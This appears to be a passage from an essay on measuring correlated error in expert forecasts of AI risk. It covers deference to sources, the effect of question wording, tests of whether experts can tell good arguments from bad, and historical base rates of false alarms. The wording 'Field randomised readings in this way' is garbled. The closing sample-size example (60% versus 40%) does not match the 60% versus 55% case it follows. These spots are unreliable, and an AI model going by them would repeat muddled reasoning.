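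The 38 resolved questions are too few for a precise estimate, and some cover subjects other than AI, such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The economists' record covered more than 200 quarters. Grace's team could build a similar record over several rounds by adding twenty short-range questions to each survey. If the team also recorded where respondents work and trained, it could estimate the correlations within and between groups separately. The correlation between groups should get the larger sample, because it affects the effective number of sources most. Kauk's language models, which learned from much the same text, show that close agreement can't replace such a record.

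It would be easier to ask people where their numbers came from. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests ways of saying this, such as admitting that you follow Ajeya Cotra, who appears to have studied the question more than anyone else. Another example describes someone who put their own numbers into a published model after half an hour's thought, without deciding whether to accept all its assumptions. A survey could ask respondents whose estimates they had seen and which one they would least like to contradict. The answers would show only the minimum amount of deference, since people don't always notice when they are deferring.

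Everybody who reads the same survey question is exposed to the same influence from its wording, so experiments that vary the wording can directly measure one kind of shared error. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, researchers' median dates for two similar milestones, the full automation of labour and machines that can do people's work, differed by more than 69 years. If the two questions describe the same event, at least one median is wrong by 34 years or more, however many people answered. Survey designers could vary the wording of the extinction question much more widely than they have so far, to see how far the median moves.

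Measuring b is harder, because it requires knowing what experts would say if the risk were negligible. One approach is to test whether people can tell good arguments from bad ones. An experimenter could randomly give machine-learning researchers either the standard argument for AI risk or an equally polished argument for a danger that specialists in another field know to be unreal. If 60% accept the first and 55% the second, their acceptance is very weak evidence that an argument is sound. Field randomised readings in this way, but with far too few participants. Reliably detecting a difference between 60% and 40% would take about 100 people for each argument.

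Selection can also make a group look more worried than the profession it comes from. Grace suggests testing for this by paying some people much more than the usual $50 to take her survey. If the people who respond only to a large payment are just as worried as the others, non-response is probably not inflating the results.

Historians could estimate b by listing earlier technologies that proved safe and counting how many had once led specialists to warn of catastrophe. Starting from a list of famous false alarms would overestimate b, because it would leave out every safe technology that alarmed nobody. Even a careful study would give a rough answer. If four out of twenty safe technologies had prompted such warnings, the best estimate of b would be 0.2, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.44.
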